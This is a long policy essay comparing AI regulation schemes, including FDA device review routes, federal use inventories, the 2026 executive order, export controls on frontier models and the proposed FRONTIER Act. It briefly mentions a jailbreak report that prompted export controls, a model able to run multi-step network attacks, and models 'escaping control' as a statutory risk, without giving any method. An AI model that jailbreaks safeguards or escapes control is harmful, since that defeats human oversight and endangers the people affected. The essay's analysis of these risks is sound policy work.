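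If deployments can leave a list too easily, agencies can empty it without anyone repealing it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, makes a version of this argument in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI often informs a person who then decides, so it can be hard to tell whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision, and some officials may use this as a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would save reviewers time, but it would also cover software that only sorts applications by date.

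So far, agencies have kept most risky uses on the list. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of the uses agencies flagged as risky in 2024 were still classified as high-impact a year later. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, more than half of them under the "principal basis" test, and upgraded eight. But nine of the downgraded uses were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, where mistakes can be serious.

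The opposite worry is that a presumption becomes a ban if leaving the list is too hard. This matters most for chip exports, where a company that fails to overcome the presumption, or is too discouraged to apply, can't sell. In the EU and in US agencies, a system that stays on the list is still legal if it has the required safeguards. Requiring them can amount to a ban for a small agency that can't afford them, but most agencies should be able to comply eventually.

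The stricter 2024 rules seem to have caused delays more than bans. OMB gave agencies up to an extra year to add safeguards to 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). That was more than half of the 351 uses agencies had flagged as risky that year. The AI kept running while the people it affected waited for protection.

Whether it is worth letting uses off the list depends on how much the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose they cost $10,000 per use and would prevent $200,000 of harm from each use that turns out to be dangerous. Releasing all 110 uses would save $1.1 million, but if six of them were dangerous, the resulting harm would cost $1.2 million. To break even, officials would need about 95% of the uses they release to be safe.

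Current US rules require more paperwork to waive one safeguard than to remove all of them with a determination. OMB could fix this by enforcing the duty to publish reasons and making determinations expire after a year. If that took three hours for each of the 110 uses, the work would take 330 hours a year across the whole government, about as long as the CFTC might take to review a single event contract.

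## Reviewing products one at a time: FDA practice

The FDA received 4,151 applications of its most common type in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, whereas the CFTC has carried out three reviews of event contracts since 2011. The FDA handles this volume partly by sorting devices into classes, so that most applicants only have to show that their product resembles an earlier one.

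### Three classes and four routes

An FDA notice (2025) gives the legal definitions of three classes of medical device. For class I devices, general duties such as registering with the agency and reporting injuries provide enough safety. Class II devices also need "special controls", which are rules for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. A device belongs in class III if it supports life, is very important to health or might pose an unreasonable risk, and nobody knows enough to say these controls would make it safe.

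Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from review. Other class II devices usually take the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove that the device itself is safe and effective.

A new type of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, even if it is fairly harmless. But the maker can file a De Novo request arguing that general or special controls are enough. Class III is therefore a rebuttable presumption for new types of device.

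*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) measured review times for 168 devices from 2024. The fees below are the standard fiscal year 2027 rates from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and small businesses pay a quarter of them.

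| Route | What the maker shows before sale | AI authorizations | Median review, 2024 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | Not on the FDA's list | No review | None |
| 510(k) | The device is equivalent to a predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) | 151 days | $28,653 |
| De Novo | The device is new, but controls make it safe enough | 40 (2.5%) | 372 days | $191,020 |
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) | None in the sample | $636,732 |

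In the earlier model, where products last two years, reviewing every product is barely better than a ban if the wait is five months, and worse than a ban if it is a year.

The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. It authorized 181 in the first half of 2026, only five more than in the same period of 2025. Growth may be slowing, but the 2026 count may be incomplete because the FDA often adds devices to its list late.

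### One product through the 510(k) route

In September 2025, the Israeli company Aidoc applied to sell software that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and a fractured pelvis. The software alerts a specialist, who can then look at that scan sooner. It doesn't make a diagnosis or move other scans down the queue.

Software that alerts specialists to urgent scans has been in class II since a 2018 De Novo decision on a stroke product, so Aidoc didn't need a new category. Aidoc's chosen predicate was its own earlier software, which looks for a tear in the aorta. In the application summary that the FDA (2026) published, Aidoc argued that both products have the same purpose, that all the conditions they look for are urgent, and that both adapt a foundation model, a large model that developers can fine-tune for many tasks.

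Aidoc then tested the software on 1,769 existing scans from six American sites, using 280 for each problem, and compared the results with the judgment of three senior radiologists. Its goals included a sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software flags) and a specificity (the share of scans without the problem that it does not flag) of at least 80%. Sensitivity ranged from 94% to 99.3% across the 11 problems, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. Alerts took 45 seconds on average, compared with about 11 for the predicate, but both are fast enough to be useful. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared the product on January 7, 2026, after 112 days.

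These results are a poor guide to how many alerts would be false in a hospital, because about half of the test scans for each problem showed that problem. If only 2% of a hospital's scans show appendicitis, slightly more than half of the appendicitis alerts would be false, even at the accuracy Aidoc measured.

False alarms also add up when software looks for 11 problems at once. If the errors were independent, nearly a quarter of scans with none of the problems would set off at least one alert. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to occur on the same difficult scans and Aidoc tested stricter settings too. False alarms may be tolerable in software that only changes which scan a doctor reads first, but comparing it with a predicate that looks for one problem doesn't show how often they happen.

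### Approving updates in advance

A clearance covers the version the FDA reviewed, but developers often want to retrain their models. Aidoc already had clearance for software that looks for free gas in the abdomen, which can indicate a perforated bowel. When it retrained the algorithm, it had to apply again, although the FDA (2025) summary describes the two versions as "identical in most aspects". Aidoc tested the new version on 394 scans. The FDA cleared it in 38 days, according to *K253265 BriefCase-Triage*, a page on a site that republishes FDA data.

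That clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

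Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain its software on scans from new machines and release the updated versions if sensitivity and specificity both stay at or above 90% on a fixed set of test scans. The company would still have to file a new application if it wanted the software to look for another disease. Over four updates, the company would save about $115,000 in 510(k) fees and avoid four waits for FDA review.

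In effect, the FDA is approving a category of future versions, with a test to decide which versions belong in it. The test has to be hard to pass by luck. If the test set contains 170 scans that show the disease, a version with a true sensitivity of 88% will score at least 90% about a quarter of the time. A company that keeps retraining and testing could eventually get a poor version through, so a good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans.

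Only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had a plan. The public also can't always check what a plan allows. For example, the summary for Aidoc's retrained software doesn't describe its plan.

### Turning single decisions into categories

The FDA's 2018 decision on stroke software has saved the agency and later applicants a lot of work. Alshahrani found that 85 later products, from 27 groups of manufacturers, have used the category the decision created. If each product had needed its own De Novo request, the manufacturers would have paid about $13.8 million more in total fees at current rates and would typically have waited seven months longer.

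Companies use most categories much less than the one for stroke. Of the 40 De Novo decisions on AI devices, 22 have led to a total of 181 later 510(k) clearances, and the stroke decision accounts for nearly half of those clearances. But many of the 18 decisions that companies haven't reused are recent, and companies have reused 16 of the 19 decisions made before 2023.

The first company in a category pays more and waits longer, and its competitors benefit. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026), a consultancy's monthly review, describes how 3Shape used another company's De Novo product as the predicate to get 510(k) clearance for AI that examines dental scans. But the first company gets a head start, which may be worth more than the extra fee.

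Each De Novo decision also sets special controls that later products must meet. On November 30, 2026, the FDA published the formal rules for two more types of AI software (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). One type, the subject of a December 2023 decision, analyzes video from cameras that patients swallow, and its controls address risks such as false positives. Careless controls would do more damage than a careless decision on one product, because every later product in the category would have to meet them.

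The FDA can also exempt a type of class II device from 510(k). It considers whether the devices have a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether their makers know what makes them work safely, and whether users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone. It also considers whether changes to the device could put it in a different class. Anyone can petition for an exemption, and the petition is granted automatically if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days.

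### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritize findings on medical images from 510(k) review. The exemption would have applied only to companies that already had a 510(k) clearance for a similar type of product, so the FDA would have reviewed a company's first product but not later ones. Companies would still have had to meet the special controls, train users and monitor their products after release.

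The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before it would have been granted by default. Carey summarizes the agency's 16-page response in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The response's strongest evidence comes from the FDA's own files. For one type of software, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

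The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice errors. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. Companies would have had to write monitoring plans, but the petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate those plans.

Most of the 48 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, a radiologists' society, pointed out that the proposed exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements to old ones. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the American College of Radiology worried about "strategically flexible interpretations" of the exemption. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it never meant to reduce safeguards, and that American patients are missing out on tools available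 elsewhere.

The holds show that reviewers ask experienced companies for more evidence, but not how many unsafe products the reviewers stop. Some companies may only have had to explain their tests better. Aidoc's record of 34 clearances from 34 submissions doesn't answer this question either, because the FDA's public database lists only successful applications. The FDA could help answer it by publishing how often a product's design or accuracy changed during a hold.

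The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans instead. These plans would help Harrison.ai update a product but would probably not allow it to launch a new one without review.

### Banning a device

The FDA has had the power to ban devices since 1976. MedTech Dive explains that before banning a device, the agency must find that it seriously deceives people or presents an unreasonable and substantial risk, and that a new label can't fix the problem. The agency usually prefers warnings or recalls. Its 2020 ban on certain electric shock devices was only its third, according to Healio's *FDA bans electrical stimulation devices for self-injury, aggression* (2020). The first two covered artificial hair fibers for implanting in the scalp and powdered medical gloves.

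The shock devices are meant to stop people with developmental disabilities from hurting themselves or attacking others. The FDA knows of only one institution that uses them this way, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports an official's 2024 estimate that about 50 people there had treatment plans that included the devices. The harms include burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

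An expert panel recommended a ban in 2014. The FDA proposed one in 2016 and adopted it in 2020, but the center sued, and a federal appeals court struck the ban down in July 2021. The FDA had banned the devices for one purpose while allowing them for others, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021). The court ruled that this unlawfully interfered with the practice of medicine. Congress gave the FDA the power to impose such a ban in December 2022, and the agency proposed it again in March 2024. The FDA has since missed several deadlines, most recently at the end of May 2026, according to JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*.

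Twelve years after the panel's recommendation, the devices were still in use, partly because of the burden of proof. The maker of a new device has to convince the FDA to let it onto the market, but to ban one already in use, the FDA has to justify the decision, respond to public comments and win in court. This burden doesn't explain the whole delay, since the agency has had clear authority since 2022 and a ban would affect only one institution.

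EU lawmakers could ban emotion recognition at work and allow it elsewhere because they were writing the law themselves. An agency can do this only if its statute lets it. Most AI systems have both good and bad uses, so a legislature that sets up an AI regulator should say explicitly whether the regulator may ban one use of a system and permit the others.

### Criticism of 510(k)

After a series of comparisons, a product can end up very different from the one that started the chain. If each new device may be two percentage points less accurate than its predicate, accuracy could fall by ten points over five steps without anyone approving a drop of that size. Predicates are also often quite different from the new product. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, found three whose predicates were for different conditions, body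 parts and types of image. About a third of the predicates that Almarie and colleagues identified didn't use AI.

Fixed standards can prevent this drift. Aidoc had to meet its accuracy goals regardless of how well the predicate performed. But such standards protect patients only if they are high enough, and a goal of 80% would let accuracy fall well below the levels Aidoc reached.

Critics also complain that few products have been shown to help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states its main finding in its title. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that makers had tested only 33 of 717 devices prospectively, meaning on new cases instead of old records. Only 56 of the tests included a person working with the software. Testing with people matters because even accurate alerts don't help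 if doctors get so many that they start to ignore them.

Some of this evidence may exist but not be public, since companies give the FDA more than the summaries include. Alshahrani adds that 510(k) is the normal route for moderate-risk devices of all kinds, so its frequent use doesn't prove that oversight is weak. Alshahrani also cites a study of 903 AI devices that found that only 43 had been recalled. That is mildly reassuring, but reports of accidents often lack the details needed to tell whether the AI caused them.

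Requiring full premarket approval for every AI device would add substantially to the FDA's workload. The agency handled 581 premarket approval applications and supplements in fiscal year 2025, and the 335 AI devices it authorized that year would have increased that number by more than half. Many of those devices only improve images or take measurements.

Requiring one trial of patient outcomes for each category would be cheaper than requiring one for each product. If a trial costs $5 million, testing all 86 products in the stroke software's category separately would cost $430 million, while a single shared trial would cost about $58,000 per product. But results for stroke may not apply to appendicitis, as the FDA argued when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Separate trials make most sense for software that acts without a doctor there to catch its mistakes.

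*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that hospitals could also limit the use of new products at first and monitor them more closely if products from the faster routes turn out to have more problems.

### An "FDA for AI"

In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by risk and require approval for the most dangerous ones before sale. Later proposals, including *Certified Safe*, apply a similar idea to frontier models. They mainly borrow the FDA's requirements that developers produce evidence before release and provide more of it for riskier products.

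Proposals for case-by-case review of AI deployments usually resemble premarket approval, which accounts for only 21 of the FDA's 1,614 AI authorizations. The agency can handle thousands of applications a year because most products have a predicate, a similar product already legally on the market that they can be compared to. A new AI regulator would start with no predicates. It could review the first product of each type thoroughly, as the FDA does with De Novo requests, but that would be slow at the start, when every type is new.

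The regulator could instead accept every AI product already on sale as a predicate. Congress did this for medical devices in 1976, and devices from before May 28 of that year can still serve as predicates. Later AI products would then be judged against today's, whether or not anyone had checked that today's were safe.

The FDA's approach also relies on knowing what a product is for, which is difficult with generative AI that can answer almost any question. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. Some people think regulators should treat such systems more like doctors than devices. The FDA has moved slightly in that direction with a discussion paper that proposes assessing a system's competence, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on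 GenAI medical devices*. An exam for doctors tests a sample of what they need to know, and examiners trust that those who pass can handle the rest. Before relying on such a test for an AI system, regulators would need evidence that a system that passes can also handle what the test leaves out.

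## Deciding on general-purpose models before release

The same general-purpose model might help a nurse write up notes or a programmer find a security flaw, and the programmer's request can look much like a hacker's. A list of forbidden activities is therefore little help in deciding whether a developer should release a model. Proposals for review before release instead select models by the computing power used to train them, their test results, or the size of the company that developed them.

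### Compute, size and capability

Computing power is the easiest criterion to measure, since a developer knows before training starts roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can still sell the model, but it has to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

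The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A "large" developer, meaning one that has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

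Both kinds of threshold can miss dangerous models. A startup that had spent $20 billion but sold only $1 billion of services would escape the stricter assessment, however capable its model was. Training also gets more efficient over time, but the bill would let officials only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If training a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and a third as many in two years, the bill would no longer cover an equally capable model trained then.

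The US government's current scheme relies on measured capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. These tests can catch a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. But the scheme could miss a model that is good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking. Developers also can't easily predict the result of a secret test, though they can ask the government about a model they are still developing.

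The scheme may also exempt a category of models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that it would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. If these are less capable than the leading models, the exemption may do little harm for now. However, nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so review before release would be the only chance to stop a dangerous one.

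### Licensing proposals and voluntary testing

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the license away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress didn't act on either proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, but it didn't require a license. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

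The government continued to test models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed this since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to it in early May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests.

By then, the case for testing had become stronger. In April, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with such models before release. The government could use the time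 to help small businesses, local election offices and others protect themselves. Without that time, they warned, a developer might release a model that was good at hacking days before the November elections, and the losing side could blame it for the result.

Ball and Frazier wanted this testing to be voluntary, partly because they doubted the president could make it compulsory. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law mainly about getting industry to supply what national defense needs. The act lets the government gather information about the country's industrial base, but Ball and Frazier thought it was a poor fit for forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting.

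### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no deadline for a decision on public release and gives nobody the power to refuse it.

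The order also includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. The clause only prevents officials from citing that section as authority for a license. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

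The June 12 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals even inside the United States, and Anthropic concluded that the only practical way to comply was to shut both models down. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, apparently triggered the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

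Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) write in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the models' return followed the department's permission.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

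About a week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had started dictating which companies could have early access to the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. In the same report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the White House doesn't grant approval for private companies' releases.

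### Whether this is licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is that officials can make these decisions in secret. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own because the president's family had invested in it.

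The libertarian Cato Institute objects from the other side. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the scheme a "licensing system in disguise" that might be worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval, but the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, under a law that defines its powers. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and outsiders don't know what made its models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough.

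The government's position accurately describes the written rules. If officials do nothing, a licensing system keeps a model off the market, while the executive order lets the developer release it. But OpenAI did wait for the government, and since June any developer that didn't wait would be taking a large risk. In practice, this is close to a presumption against release for the few models the government worries about.

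The only two cases so far don't show what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Londoño expects the government to retaliate against such companies. Yet by Londoño's account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is right, cooperating didn't protect Anthropic either. That makes the scheme less predictable than a license, which a company can rely on once it has one.

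The administration could answer some of this criticism by publishing the detailed framework it finished in August. It hadn't done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Adam Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published, and that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The hacking tests could stay classified. A small company mainly needs to know whether the scheme covers its model, how long a review takes and how to challenge the outcome.

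### Who could block a release

| Scheme | Who can stop a release | On what test | Time limit | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 executive order | Nobody, under the order itself | None for release; hacking tests decide which models are covered | Up to 30 days of government access | In force, with details unpublished in October 2026 |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | None published | None published; the June controls lasted 18 days | Lifted June 30 |
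| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | Capabilities, safeguards and the risk that remains | Congress would set one | A company's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A bill, in committee in September 2026 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer wouldn't need approval to release a model but would have to publish a report on it, and large developers would have to register. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model before or after release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk has to come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.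 A model that helped 100 attackers injure ten people each might not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
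3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days unless renewed on new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

A developer that requested a hearing on the tenth day might get a decision on the fortieth, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. Until then, courts could hear constitutional claims but couldn't review whether the evidence was sufficient. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have ended before any judge looked at the evidence. But the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order in writing and send Congress a copy within three days.

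The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems meant to prevent a repeat of June, though an official could try to get around it by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from a rival country.

In September, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Saxena (2026) reported that month in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

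OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes compulsory testing without a veto. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and recommend precautions. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

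This is very different from the licensing agency Altman suggested in 2023. OpenAI would be among the first companies covered, so it has an obvious interest in an evaluator that can't reject a model. Publication could still have some effect, because a company that ignored a clear warning would have trouble defending itself after an accident. The deadline rule is harder to defend for the most dangerous models. An understaffed evaluator, as CAISI may well be, would let them through by default, and a model that is difficult to assess is more likely to still be under review at the deadline.

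Aviation regulation, on which Anthropic has modeled a proposal, puts much more of the burden on the manufacturer. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA can also ground a design it has already certified. After two crashes, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 until late 2020. OpenAI's blueprint gives the government neither power, and the FRONTIER Act gives it only something like the power to ground a design.

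The FAA can require a lot of evidence before approving an aircraft because engineers largely agree on how to test a wing. An AI regulator with the same powers but no equally good test would have to either refuse models or approve them on weak evidence.

### Developers' own release gates

Developers also have internal rules for deciding when to release a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, bases the required safeguards on what a model can do. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, so it was applying a presumption to itself by requiring the extra safeguards until tests showed they were unnecessary.

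The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

These gates cost the government nothing, and the people running them know the model better than any outsider. But the company seeking to release the model also decides whether it passes, and can change the rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

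The FRONTIER Act would make such promises harder to break. A large developer would have to follow its published framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The government would set minimum requirements for what the framework covers. The developer could still rewrite the framework, but would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

### Few models, hard reviews

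The best argument for reviewing frontier models individually is that there are few of them. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each review takes 5,000 hours, nearly 17 times as long as a CFTC review. Reviewing them all would take about 67 staff-years, compared with the 1,333 the CFTC would need to review every event contract trading in May 2026.

Updates could add a lot of work. If each of the 24 models had 11 significant updates in its first year and every update needed a full review, the total would be 800 staff-years. If reviewing each update took only 500 hours, the total would be 140. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes are large enough to need a full review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for this, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the details to regulations. An update that lets the model run programs on its own may deserve more attention than one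 that greatly improves its French.

Staff time also costs much less than delay. At $200 an hour, a 5,000-hour review costs $1 million. If the model would bring its developer and users $10 million of benefits a day, waiting 30 days for the result costs $300 million. To justify that cost, the review would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by about 30 percentage points, which is implausible for most models. For a $100 billion catastrophe, 0.3 points would be enough. A long wait is therefore hard to justify if the concern is damage near the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's range, and the regulator would do better to hire more reviewers and finish sooner. Developers can also reduce the cost of delay by letting a limited group use the model during the review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

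It is much less certain how much a review lowers the risk. Suppose testers try 1,000 ways to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and none works. If these are a fair sample of what users will try, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attempts will succeed. But 10 million attempts could still produce up to 30,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so the true number could be higher. In the case of Fable 5, another company reported a jailbreak after Anthropic said that officials had tested the model and been satisfied.

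Reviewers are probably better at measuring what a model can do than at showing that its safeguards will hold. A review could therefore be more useful for warning people about a model's capabilities than for deciding whether to approve it. If testers find that a model can break into hospital systems, hospitals can use the next few weeks to fix their software, even if nobody can prove the model's safeguards are adequate.

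### Limiting discretion

A regulator that reviews only a few dozen models a year, all from a handful of companies, has unusual power over each of them. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since the FDA makes thousands of decisions a year and most attract no such suspicion. But the FDA has public criteria and many similar cases, so an applicant can often tell if it is being treated worse than its competitors. Favoritism would be harder to detect among a few dozen very different models.

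Written reasons and a right to go to court both help. US courts may require both if they decide that a model's output is protected speech. When governments have required permission to show a film, the Supreme Court has insisted on a prompt decision, quick access to a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. A 45-day provisional order that courts can't fully review might not meet those requirements, though it is unclear whether judges would treat an order about a model's hacking ability as censorship.

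None of these protections determines what the government should do when the evidence is unclear. For irreversible harm, it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a short restriction and require stronger evidence for a longer one. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this approach with its two kinds of order.

### Approving the model and restricting its uses

Even a perfect review of a model wouldn't settle how people may use it. The emotion software in the call centre could run on a model that had passed every test for hacking and weapons, and an employer in the EU would still break the law by using the software on staff. Bans on particular uses are not enough either, because they do little to stop criminals. A model that can do enormous damage in one misuse therefore needs attention before release.

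Governments can therefore use both methods. A national regulator would test the few most capable models for dangers that exist wherever the model is used. Lawmakers would restrict particular uses by category, and specialist agencies would review individual products where needed, as the FDA does for medical software. The developer would be accountable for the model, and the employer or hospital would be accountable for how it uses the model.

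The EU already works broadly like this, except that its model rules impose duties instead of requiring approval. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar division in the United States. It would stop states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose, audit and report incidents related to catastrophic risks, but states could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. For example, a state could ban employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, without having to evaluate any model.

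The bill would also let the Secretary restrict a dangerous model for "particular purposes or uses", or only for certain people, or until the developer adds a specified safeguard. A narrow order could suspend a model's ability to scan other people's networks without affecting the nurse's notes. The FDA lacked this explicit power to ban one use and permit others when it first tried to ban electric shock devices. A narrow order works only if the developer can separate the uses, which may be difficult. Everyone lost access under the June controls, even though they applied only to foreign nationals.

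## Keeping review quality up when reviewers are short of time

An understaffed agency may approve products that a careful reviewer would have stopped. Researchers have looked for this effect at the FDA and the US Patent Office.

### Drugs approved near a deadline

In 1992, the FDA gained the power to charge drug companies substantial fees and promised faster decisions in return. By 2008, it aimed to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months. That year, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more problems. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

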